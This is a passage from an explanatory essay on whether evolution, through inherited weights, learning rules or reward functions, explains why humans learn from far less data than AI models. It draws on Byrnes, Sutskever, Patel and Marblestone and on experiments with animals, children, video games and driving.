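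Such a part can still inherit a lot. Byrnes lists the rules for changing connections, the rules for producing outputs, the large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. Similarly, an untrained convolutional network can't recognise anything because its weights are random, but its architecture means it will need many fewer examples. So an animal could have a strong evolved prior without inheriting any useful weights.

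Some people use "pretraining" loosely for any strong bias that evolution built in, so their disagreement with Byrnes is partly about words. The factual disagreement is over whether the learning parts of the brain can do anything useful before any experience.

Learning from scratch also differs from learning from one's surroundings. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song sounds right but has no instructions for singing it. The bird practises until its brainstem judges the song to be right. Every bird of the species would sing much the same song, and biologists would rightly call it innate, though each bird had learned to sing it.

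### Rewards and emotions

The bird inherits a goal and learns how to reach it. Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, suspects that such inherited goals explain much of the brain's efficiency. He told Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025) that AI researchers favour mathematically simple loss functions, such as predicting the next token. Evolution may instead have built many specific loss functions for different brain areas and stages of development, which together act as a curriculum. Marblestone calls this a hunch. It adds to Byrnes's account more than it competes with it, and Marblestone adopts Byrnes's division of the brain in an essay for Asterisk, *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*.

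Patel pointed out that this would make the small genome less puzzling, since a reward function can be a single line of computer code. A thousand lines of 50 characters, at eight bits per character, take up 400,000 bits, less than 0.01% of the human genome's capacity. The true total must be higher, because a line such as "flinch at spiders" is useless without circuits that can detect a spider. Marblestone agrees, and thinks much of the genetic information about the brain specifies such circuits.

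Inherited rewards also have to work for things no ancestor ever met. Marblestone explains Byrnes's solution with the example of a spider. An inborn detector triggers a flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. Part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, learns to predict the flinch from the brain activity just before it. Its inputs include concepts the cortex has learned, so the word "spider" can eventually trigger the same response. The genome has to specify the crude detector and how the predictor learns, but it doesn't have to specify the word.

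The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests that emotions play a related role by shaping a person's value function in some way that evolution has hardcoded. He infers this from the case of a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage, which he described to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

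A value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for instance, can tell that something went wrong without waiting to lose the game. Suppose a task has ten choices with two options each, and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences succeeds. A learner that finds out only at the end whether it succeeded needs about 512 attempts on average to find the right sequence, while one that gets a reliable signal after every choice knows it after a single attempt.

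If that signal worked only for this task, evolution would already have had to find all ten answers, so the work of finding them would have moved to the outer loop. An inherited value function reduces learning more when it applies to many tasks. Pain, for example, helps animals avoid fire, thorns and falls. Sutskever similarly thinks that emotions serve people well in a changed world because they are simple. He gives hunger as an exception, because it misleads people where food is abundant.

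The brain-damage case is weak evidence that the value function is inherited. It resembles the case of one of the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who had frontal cortex damage from a tumour. If the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes argues, the damage may have destroyed learned links between situations and feelings but left the inborn feelings intact. Sutskever also says that anything a learner can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. On that view, inherited emotions would help people learn faster but wouldn't let them learn anything they couldn't learn otherwise.

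### A brain in two parts

In *Two subsystems*, the next post in the series, Byrnes names the two parts of the brain that his account requires. The learning subsystem learns from scratch. The steering subsystem contains inborn circuits, which control reflexes directly and send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

| | Learning subsystem | Steering subsystem |
|---|---|---|
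| Main regions | Cortex (including the hippocampus), striatum, cerebellum | Hypothalamus, brainstem |
| Share of human brain volume | Over 90% | Under 10% |
| What development supplies | Learning rules, architecture and settings | Working circuits for reflexes, drives and rewards |
| What experience changes | A vast number of connections | A few settings, such as how aggressive a mouse is after winning fights |

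Byrnes uses the division to explain why a squirrel and a person learn such different things with similar learning machinery. In his simplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts, and the person's brainstem rewards high social status.

The division also explains why the brain processes visual input twice. In mice, a dark shape that expands overhead usually means a diving bird, and a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. The genome could not connect the escape circuit to the visual cortex, because learning determines which cortical neurons represent an expanding shape. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own visual system, the superior colliculus.

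Older theories also separated a primitive "lizard brain" from a newer, more intelligent one. Byrnes rejects the idea that one part evolved later, since the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. He criticizes much of the debate about innateness, including Zador's paper, for treating the brain as a single unit when one part may be almost entirely inborn and another almost entirely learned.

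The most direct biological support comes from counts of cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases that classify mouse brain neurons by which genes are active in them. One researcher estimated in 2004 that the cortex might contain up to 1,000 types. The atlases instead show the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum consist largely of the same few types repeated many times. Marblestone explains that inborn circuits tend to need many cell types because growing neurons use marker molecules to find the right partners without learning.

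Repetition would also have made it easy to enlarge the learning subsystem. Chen and Macosko note that the human lineage's cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, mainly through extra divisions of the cells that produce neurons. Adding copies of an existing module takes little new genetic information, so the cortex could have grown this way even under Worden's strict limit on how fast selection can add such information.

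The counts of cell types do not show that connections in the cortex start out random. Neurons of a single type could carry different amounts of a marker depending on where they are, and Shuvaev and colleagues' code needed only a short label for each neuron to generate the wiring of a skilled network. Chen and Macosko's interpretation is also not independent of Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing, although other teams collected most of the data.

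Byrnes offers two further arguments. First, he thinks every area of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, and it is hard to see how one algorithm could handle vision, language and planning unless each area learned its job from different inputs. The second argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations so that later cells can pick out the useful ones. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and the whole genome could hold only an eighth of a bit for each. In fruit flies, the equivalent cells are wired differently even in genetically identical individuals. If each animal's mixture is partly random, evolution cannot set in advance how later cells should respond to it, so they have to learn.

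### Objections from the visual cortex

The random-wiring argument is strongest for the cerebellum and the fly. A reader's comment on Byrnes's post gives several reasons to doubt it for the cortex. Neighbouring neurons in the sensory areas respond to similar things and form orderly maps, which are similar even in species whose lineages separated as long as 64 million years ago. Even if each cell's inputs were drawn at random from nearby cells, those inputs would resemble one another, and evolution could use that order. Connections between the layers of the cortex are also far from random in adult animals.

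The most serious objection is the commenter's question of why evolution would leave every animal to discover edges for itself when the world has always contained them. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular angle, and experimenters have found such neurons in animals whose eyelids had been closed since before they could see.

Byrnes replies that learning can begin before the eyes open. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the developing retina and may serve as artificial training images for the cortex. If so, the animal inherits a mechanism that generates training data and uses it to train its own weights. This would still be learning from scratch by his definition, but it weakens the contrast with pretraining, because the animal would first open its eyes with an already partly trained visual cortex.

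The commenter also questions whether a brain has any moment that corresponds to setting the initial weights, because neurons multiply, migrate, connect and lose connections over a long period and are already active for much of it. The commenter grants that a program could reach a similar state by learning from scratch, though it might take longer without the shortcuts that evolution put in the cortex, which are what matter for sample efficiency.

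Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby go further and argue that the mind contains many inborn modules for particular tasks. Byrnes expects most of them to reject his account of the cortex.

### What young animals can do

If Byrnes is right, anything useful that a newborn does without learning it must come from outside the cortex. He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, which concludes that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord may likewise control the zebra foal's early movements, in which case those movements are not evidence that the rest of its brain is pretrained.

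The age at which an ability appears can mislead us about whether it is innate. An ability present at birth may have been learned in the womb, and by three months an infant has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. An ability that appears later may still come from maturation, as Karpathy suggests. Better evidence comes from animals that grew up without the experience, or even the brain activity, that learning would require.

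In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) raised zebrafish in an anaesthetic that stops neurons from firing. Young zebrafish normally swim along with a moving visual pattern, which keeps them in place in a current. After the researchers washed the drug out, the fish turned the right way 75 to 90 per cent of the time. Neither sight nor spontaneous waves of activity could have trained these circuits, so development must have wired them almost completely. But the circuits lie mainly in the midbrain and hindbrain, which Byrnes already regards as inborn. The result shows that a genome can supply working weights, but not that it does so in a cortex.

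The hippocampus, part of the learning subsystem, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Langston, Ainge and colleagues (2010), in *Development of the Spatial Representation System in the Rat*, recorded from rat pups as they first explored an open space outside the nest, at about 16 days old. Place cells were already active, though they became more precise over the following weeks. The pups could not have inherited a map of that space, but they seem to have had machinery that could start mapping any space at once. An inherited architecture would provide such machinery, although two weeks in the nest may have helped tune it.

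The evidence on faces is mixed. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for six months to two years. When they were then shown pictures, they looked at faces more than at objects. But in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, by Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), face-deprived monkeys did not prefer faces. They also lacked the patches of cortex that respond to faces in other monkeys, though they had developed patches for other things they had seen, such as hands. An inborn detector outside the cortex could explain Sugita's result, and Byrnes thinks human newborns have one that draws their attention to faces. The missing patches are hard to explain if the cortex comes with face-recognition weights already in place.

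Newly hatched chicks show how a crude preference can guide learning. In *Visually inexperienced chicks exhibit spontaneous preference for biological motion patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005), chicks with no visual experience watched animations made only of moving points of light. They approached points that moved like a walking animal more readily than points that moved in other ways, and a walking cat attracted them as much as a walking hen. This preference keeps a chick near something that moves like an animal but doesn't identify its mother, so the chick then learns the details by imprinting.

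Zador's deer mice dig their own species' kind of burrow even when another species has raised them. This shows that they inherit something, but it fits any of these accounts. They may inherit the movements, or, like Byrnes's bird, they may inherit a sense of when a tunnel is long enough and learn to dig until it is. To distinguish these two possibilities, researchers would have to check whether a mouse's first burrow is already typical of its species or becomes so with practice.

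### Raising blank networks in an animal's world

Researchers can also give an artificial animal a known set of built-in features and see what it learns. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) built virtual copies of the tanks from two earlier studies of zebrafish. Each artificial fish saw through a single forward-facing camera, and its network learned by reinforcement to turn the raw images into movements.

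The fish were rewarded only for curiosity. The researchers tried four versions of this reward, each encouraging the fish to seek out experiences that were hard to predict. Scientists usually program simulated shoals with rules for staying close to other fish and swimming in the same direction, but these fish had no such rules. They moved at random at first and swam in groups by the end of training.

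The earlier study had summarised how real zebrafish behave with a simple formula. If a fish has N₁ others on one side and N₂ on the other, the probability that it turns towards the N₁ side is:

P = *p* × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − *p*) × 1/2

Here *p* is the share of time the fish spends responding to others. The rest of the time it is equally likely to turn either way. In real fish *p* rose from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. With two fish on one side and one on the other, a six-day-old therefore chooses the larger group about 50 per cent of the time, and an adult about 59 per cent. In the artificial fish *p* rose similarly, and with all four kinds of curiosity it reached at least the level of real adults.

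McGraw and colleagues think this happens because other fish are the least predictable things in a young fish's surroundings, so a curious fish learns to keep them in view. The behaviour also appeared in a more realistic setting, where particles drifted and light rippled, so other fish were not the only things moving.

In another experiment, the researchers raised blue and orange artificial fish in separate groups, stopped all learning, and let each fish choose between the two colours. Most spent nearly all their time with the colour they had grown up with. Real zebrafish in a comparable test spent about 62 per cent of their time with the familiar type. Artificial fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and most of those whose curiosity reward was a thousand times weaker developed none. So the preference depended on both the built-in reward and experience of other fish.

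The artificial fish did not behave exactly like real ones. Real fish often swam side by side, while the artificial fish tended to follow one another, probably because their single eye was at the front instead of one being on each side. When the other side was empty, a group of three fish also attracted the artificial fish more than a single fish did, which was not true of zebrafish.

These experiments show that shoaling does not require inherited weights or a specifically social reward, which weakens any argument that infers an inborn module directly from a universal behaviour. They do not show how real zebrafish come to shoal, and they provide little evidence about sample efficiency, because the researchers divided training into 20 equal stages and compared each with one day of a real fish's life. The order of development matched, but the agents and the fish may have had very different amounts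 of experience.

Justin Wood's laboratory, which ran the fish study, has compared the data needs of chicks and neural networks more directly. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) used chicks that had grown up in bare chambers where they saw only one object. The researchers sent a virtual agent through a copy of the chamber and trained transformers on the images it recorded. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. They learned without labels, using the fact that images close together in time usually show the same thing. Like the chicks, they learned to recognise the object from new angles.

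Here the learning rule relied on a regularity that holds almost everywhere, and the network needed no inherited knowledge of objects. The result suggests that part of the data gap comes from the kind of data networks usually get, since a moving animal sees the same object from many angles in succession. But the task involved only a single object in an empty room, and a chick also has to walk, feed and imprint in its first days.

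### Which data each kind of inheritance would save

The three accounts imply different savings for an engineer who wants to copy what evolution did.

| What evolution supplied | Experience it would save | Experience still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Practice at skills the ancestors needed, such as walking | Most of the practice at new skills |
| Architecture and learning rules | Some examples in any domain, old or new, with the right regularities | Enough examples to build each skill from nothing |
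| Reward and value functions | Trial and error, and feedback from others | Observation of how the world works |

Sutskever thinks there is a strong case that evolution supplied a lot for vision, hearing and movement. Robots would benefit most from inheritance of that kind, though their developers can copy trained weights from one robot to the next.

Better rewards would mainly shorten the later stages of a language model's training, in which it attempts tasks and people or programs grade the results. Most of its data comes from pretraining, where every token already supplies a correct answer, so a richer reward function would add little there unless it changed which data the model sees. An animal's rewards do change which data it learns from. If one moment in ten normally teaches an infant something about people, and an inborn interest in faces and voices raises this to five in ten, the infant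 needs a fifth of the hours to learn the same amount. A developer could try to get a similar effect by letting a model choose its own training text.

Inherited learning rules would be the most valuable to copy, because they could reduce the data needed at every stage. They are also the hardest to identify, since nobody yet knows what rule the cortex uses. The clearest test is a skill that no ancestor had, such as programming. Inherited weights should help little there, while a better learning rule should help as much as anywhere else. This is why Sutskever regards people's ability to learn mathematics and coding as evidence against a complicated inherited prior.

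## Do people learn things that no evolved prior prepared them for?

Sutskever set out this argument, the objection from recent skills, in his November 2025 interview with Patel. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution could have built a complicated prior for a skill that was useful to our ancestors for millions of years.
2. Vision, hearing and movement are such skills. Mathematics and coding are not, because they did not exist until recently.
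3. People still learn mathematics and coding well and reliably.
4. Whatever makes people good at learning is therefore probably "not so much a complicated prior" as something more fundamental about how they learn.

The second premise holds for programming. People have programmed electronic computers for about 80 years, or four generations at 20 years each. Even the loosest limit on selection, 600 bits per generation, would allow only 2,400 bits in that time, and only if programming skill strongly affected how many children people had. Language is a weaker example because it is old enough for selection to have acted on it. *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations* describes a long dispute over whether evolution gave people biases specific to language or culture produced most of the structure of language. Sutskever also mentions language but puts more weight on mathematics and coding.

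The third premise needs qualifying. The psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010) that in most times and places, people's exact arithmetic has stopped at "one", "two" and "many". A pupil who has five hours of mathematics a week, 36 weeks a year, for 12 years spends 2,160 hours on it, whereas toddlers learn to see and walk without lessons. This contrast suggests that evolution helped more with seeing and walking than with mathematics, as Sutskever accepts. But at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, those hours amount to only about 4.3 million words, so people learn school mathematics slowly, though from little data.

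Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, raised this puzzle in 1870, when he argued that foraging peoples had far more brainpower than their way of life required. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution. Sutskever's conclusion is far more modest, but both arguments depend on the same weak assumption, that if evolution prepared people for a skill, it must have done so because that skill was useful.

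### The cost of each further skill

In his second argument, Patel supposes that pretraining on trillions of tokens only gives a model what evolution already gave humans. A pretrained model should then need about as little data as an educated adult to learn its next skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that it needs more. Developers pay for specialists to show models how to turn old files into polished Word documents or draft securities filings. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times.

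Sutskever makes a similar point by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

One reply to Patel's argument is that models can learn quickly without any change to their weights. According to a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, a frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example in its prompt, and it can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. The same model therefore looks more efficient when it learns from its prompt than when it learns through further training. This answers part of the argument, but what a model learns from a prompt normally lasts only while the text is in its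 context, whereas a person who learns a programming language retains it.

Developers' spending also does not show how much data a model needs. Patel explains that they can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, which makes even very wasteful training profitable. A fairer test would give a pretrained model and an educated adult the same lessons and compare the results. Patel reports no such test, so his comparison is more convincing about which learner needs more data than about how much more.

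Patel's argument also depends on what "catching up with evolution" includes. Pretraining changes a model's weights but not its training algorithm, so it could replace knowledge that evolution supplied, but not better learning rules. If evolution mainly supplied knowledge, it would be hard to explain why models still need so much training to learn further skills after pretraining. His evidence therefore counts against inherited knowledge as the explanation, but it is what one would expect if people inherit a better way of learning.

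### Old abilities in new uses

Pinker answers Wallace by arguing that people apply old abilities to new subjects through analogy. Ordinary language is full of such analogies. Just as a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, a traffic light "goes" from green to red and an inheritance "goes" to a nephew.

Pinker thinks these are more than figures of speech, because the same inferences work in each case. An object that has moved from X to Y is now at Y and no longer at X, just as a variable that has changed from 3 to 5 is now 5 and no longer 3. Someone who can reason about positions therefore has part of what they need to reason about variables. Similarly, reasoning about pushes and pulls can support reasoning about causes, since in both cases one can ask what would have happened otherwise.

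Pinker cites children's mistakes as evidence that the analogies are active in the mind. One child asked for some reading "behind the dinner", using a spatial word to talk about time. The child probably did not copy this phrase from an adult. In several experiments, simple spatial reasoning also interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession. This evidence supports a link between the abilities, but it does not show how many fewer examples a person needs to learn algebra because of that link.

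Neuroscientists have a related idea called neuronal recycling. *A cultural side effect* explains that reading and mathematics are too recent for evolution to have produced circuits dedicated to them, so they have to take over existing circuits that already do something similar and can still change. For example, *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* reports that words compete with faces and objects for parts of the visual cortex.

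Arithmetic seems to reuse brain circuits for space. *Evidence for a visuospatial bias in decimal number comparison* describes how people commonly overestimate the results of simple additions and underestimate those of subtractions. Their responses shift right when they add and left when they subtract, and both shifts involve the brain network that tracks space during eye movements.

All primates may also have inherited a system for judging approximate quantities, which could help people learn exact arithmetic. However, *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* notes that similar representations of number have emerged in artificial networks trained for other visual tasks, so a brain that learns to see may acquire a rough sense of number without inheriting one separately. This sense is not enough for arithmetic, because numerical ability varies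 greatly between cultures. *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* argues that arithmetic also needs language and other cultural practices.

Brain-imaging studies of programmers bear directly on Sutskever's example. Liu, Kim and colleagues scanned expert programmers for *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (2020) and found that reading code activated a network at the front and sides of the brain that also handles formal logic. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues likewise found that programmers relied mainly on regions that serve many kinds of difficult thinking.

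Researchers at Johns Hopkins University scanned students' brains before and after their first Python programming course. Rosen (2025) reports in *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program* that after the course, groups of neurons in the logic regions represented the meaning of the code. The same groups had responded to the programs' algorithms before the course, when the students read them in plain English. The students seem to have learned a new notation for ideas they already had.

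Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, suggested that people might be born with this capacity. The experiment can't show that, because the students had already had about two decades to learn to reason about conditions and repeated steps. It does support the idea that people reuse old abilities, whether those abilities evolved or were learned in childhood.

Recycling is also hard to refute in its broadest form. A referee of *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* suggested the idea would be more useful if some cultural inventions did not depend on it. The paper replies that every invention must, by definition, take over brain areas that first did something else. That would be true even of a brain that could learn anything equally well. The more testable claim is that older circuits limit how much people and cultures can differ in how they learn an invention. The paper says the evidence from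 writing and arithmetic largely supports this.

### Skills that people made learnable

Mathematics and programming are recent in evolutionary terms, but people invented them and chose which notations and teaching methods to keep, so they are not a random sample of new tasks. A notation that few pupils could master would probably have died out or been used only by a few specialists. Culture can therefore make a task fit people's evolved priors better by changing the task, which takes far less time than changing the genome.

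Some programming languages are designed to use what people already know about fitting objects together, so beginners have less to learn. In Scratch, each instruction is a block with sockets and holes that show which other blocks fit. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* reports that such languages let children and adults write programs within minutes, even if they have never seen code.

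This reply weakens the inference that evolution didn't prepare people for a skill because the skill is new, but it leaves part of the gap between people and language models unexplained. Language models train on the same notations, textbooks and worked examples, so they also benefit from centuries of simplification. Culture gives people an advantage over models only where it has adapted a skill to something that people have and models lack, such as a body that can handle blocks.

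### A task that neither evolution nor culture prepared

A better test of general learning ability would use a task that neither selection nor culture had shaped. Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026) tried to create one in *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*. They tested 141 children aged 3 to 13 in the United States and among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon who live mainly by hunting, gathering, fishing and farming.

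In the first experiment, 97 children watched an adult carry out four steps of a ball-sorting pattern, such as red to the left bin, blue to the right, red to the left and blue to the right. The children then had to continue the pattern without instructions or feedback. On average, their answers captured 82 per cent of the features the researchers measured, such as which colour went into which bin.

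The researchers then hid one move at a time and tried to predict it from the rest of the child's answer. A model that looked for short rules predicted the moves better than models that only tracked which moves tended to follow one another. It was the best model for 95 of the 97 children and also did best among the 21 who had never been to school.

In the second experiment, 43 Tsimane' children saw a row of four to six shapes and had to make a similar pattern with different shapes, sometimes in a longer row. A row of 12 places with three kinds of block allows 531,441 arrangements. Across all the tasks that required generalising, 45 per cent of the children's answers exactly matched one that the researchers had listed in advance as correct. The other answers needed an average of 1.7 changes to match one.

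These results support Sutskever's view that people have a general ability to learn from little data. This ability still involves a prior, because many rules can fit the same few shapes. The researchers' model favours short rules built from a few basic operations, such as repeating something, and which rules are short depends on which operations are included.

Pitt and colleagues caution that the children had practised finding patterns in everyday life, and that the results do not rule out separate learning mechanisms for language or space. The ability may be partly inborn, but the experiment does not show how much.

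### A video game without its familiar cues

Video games are also new, and people learn them much faster than artificial agents that start from random weights. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much of this speed comes from what people already know. They built a game in which a character must climb ladders, avoid spikes and a monster, fetch a key and reach a door. They then redrew it to hide familiar cues, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. Some versions changed the controls or the direction of gravity.

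A different group of 120 people played each version. The researchers asked them to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but did not tell them the goal.

| Version | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Screen turned so that gravity pulls sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
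| Empty space filled with textures that look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
| Misleading textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks, hidden among many dummy blocks | 7.7 |
| All these visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. With all visual cues hidden, players explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. The 20-minute average may therefore understate how hard this version was.

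To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, the researchers gave a smaller game to a reinforcement learning agent with an extra reward for curiosity. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the agent. The agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network is built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

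The researchers conclude that general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth exploring, matter more than specific knowledge about keys and spikes. The figures support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, because the versions of the game that tested the general assumptions also hid specific knowledge. Hiding what the objects meant multiplied players' time by 2.4, and then hiding where the objects were multiplied it by a further 1.8. Hiding which surfaces were usable multiplied players' time by 2.6, and then removing visual similarity multiplied it by a further 1.6.

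### How much of the players' knowledge was evolved?

Nobody inherits the knowledge that keys open doors or that the left arrow moves a character left. Players must have learnt these things, so at least part of the slowdown came from the loss of learnt knowledge.

A recent experiment shows that an artificial system can also learn such knowledge. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) uses a network trained on pictures and text to judge which past experiences an agent would learn most from. The researchers changed only the images shown to this network, redrawing keys as lava or replacing all objects with abstract patterns. The agent then learnt more slowly and succeeded less often. The network's knowledge of keys and doors came entirely from training data.

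Other assumptions could have evolved. Dubey and colleagues cite studies in which infants treat objects as connected wholes at about two months, start to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. They note that the knowledge infants gain first is also the most important in the game. But an early ability is not necessarily inborn, and the players were adults, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of childhood learning.

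It does suggest that familiar visual cues explain only part of people's advantage. In a simple version of the game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent needed about four million actions, a 1,300-fold gap. When the researchers removed the cues about what objects were and how to use them, people needed 6,500 key presses and the agent still needed about four million actions, a 600-fold gap. Hiding all the cues made people 11 times slower at the larger game. If it slowed them as much in the simple version, they would still need about 120 times fewer actions than that agent, though models have since become much better at learning games.

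The rest of the gap could come from a better way of learning or from knowledge the researchers left intact. Players still knew that things fall, that their key presses moved something and that a game has a goal. When the researchers played a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they found it extremely hard to finish, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

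Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What a learner driver already knows

People often cite driving as a recent skill that humans learn with little data. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and Sutskever says ten. But Sutskever mentions driving while discussing how evolution might explain good vision, so he does not use it as a clear case against an evolved prior. Like a player of the original video game, a learner driver starts with a great deal of knowledge. A plausible division is:

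| Source | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Evolution | Eyes and a brain suited to learning to see, a body that can make precise movements, pain and fear of collisions, and general learning rules |
| Life before the first lesson | Recognising cars, people and signs, predicting how they move, reading, understanding an instructor, and years of watching traffic |
| Lessons | Steering and braking smoothly, judging the car's width, checking mirrors, and doing all this at once |

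Some items could belong in more than one row. Sutskever recalls that by five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. He takes this as a sign that evolution may have helped with vision, but five years of seeing is also a lot of experience. He thinks teenagers can correct their own driving because they sense at once how well they are doing. They may inherit a fear of crashing, but they have to learn what drifting out of a lane looks like.

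At 15 waking hours a day, a 16-year-old has been awake for about 87,600 hours, over 4,000 times as long as the lessons last. Whether one counts those hours changes the comparison with self-driving cars enormously. The LessWrong essay reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, and that Tesla's customers have driven about ten billion with its supervised self-driving software. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that gives:

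| | Hours driven | Compared with 20 hours of lessons | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times as many | 76 times as many |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times as many | 3,800 times as many |

Patel estimates a gap of at least a thousand to ten thousand times, even with childhood included, which fits Tesla's total but not Waymo's. Neither total is a good measure of how much data the software needed. The companies may not have trained on every mile, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The software also has to run on a computer small enough for a car, so it may need more data than a larger network would.

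The essay describes a teenager as having had nearly two decades of pretraining and needing only a little extra training on driving. Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare the driving lessons alone with a company's whole training set. But he points out that no known algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then learn to drive from 30 hours in a real car. If one existed, he thinks a company would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

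The essay's author accepts that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied real driving. That is still far more than 30 hours, although the system, unlike a human learner, would not have had a childhood first.

In Byrnes's comparison, both learners have a similar amount of experience, so it is stronger evidence of a human advantage than the 20 hours of lessons are. But it does not show where the advantage comes from. A child's inborn drives, visual system and learning rules all differ from an artificial agent's, and any of these differences could make 18 years of experience more useful. Roads, cars and signs were also built for human eyes and reaction times, which could explain part of the advantage.

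### Which version of the objection survives

Even when a skill is recent, evolved priors could still be the main reason people learn it from little data. A prior that evolved for handling objects or finding one's way can also help with variables and computer code, and people also inherit a general learning method.

Evolution cannot have given people anything specific to calculus, Python or road signs. Whatever it contributed to these skills has to be general enough to work in areas our ancestors never encountered, and people must learn the rest during their lives. People therefore cannot have inherited a large store of knowledge about modern skills, but they could have inherited a powerful prior made of general rules, which is also the kind that a small genome can hold.

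People may also learn quickly because they have a fundamentally better way of learning, which is the explanation Sutskever prefers. If that were the whole explanation, they should stay fast even when little of what they know applies. Instead, people slowed down elevenfold in the fully redrawn video game and explored almost at random, which suggests that they depend heavily on knowledge and abilities they already have. Yet Tsimane' children who had never been to school could continue an unfamiliar pattern after seeing only four steps of it. People therefore seem to have both a better way of learning and useful prior knowledge, but no experiment has yet measured how much data each one saves in learning mathematics or programming.

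## What besides evolution could explain why people need so little data?

The June 2026 LessWrong essay that treats a learner driver's childhood as pretraining similarly argues that most of the overall gap between people and neural networks disappears once its causes are separated. Adults already know a great deal when they start a new task, much of it from their senses. Their brains are larger than today's models, and they can practise in imagination. Evolution supplied some useful rewards, such as curiosity. Developers have also had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful. The essay argues that familiar methods will probably close most of the remaining gap, mainly by using more computation on each example.

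The essay does not estimate how much of the gap each cause explains, but Byrnes's comments on it and Patel's replies to similar arguments help show how much each cause could explain.

### Sight, sound and touch

A child takes in far more through the senses than through words. The essay estimates the visual input from the optic nerve. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and measurements in guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second. The two eyes see much the same scene, so the essay assumes the second adds only 20 per cent. This gives 12 million bits per second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the roughly 200 million seconds a child has been awake by the age of 12. The largest open collections of training text contain about 40 trillion tokens, or 1.6 × 10^14 bits at four bits per token. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much information through the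 eyes as a model gets from the text.

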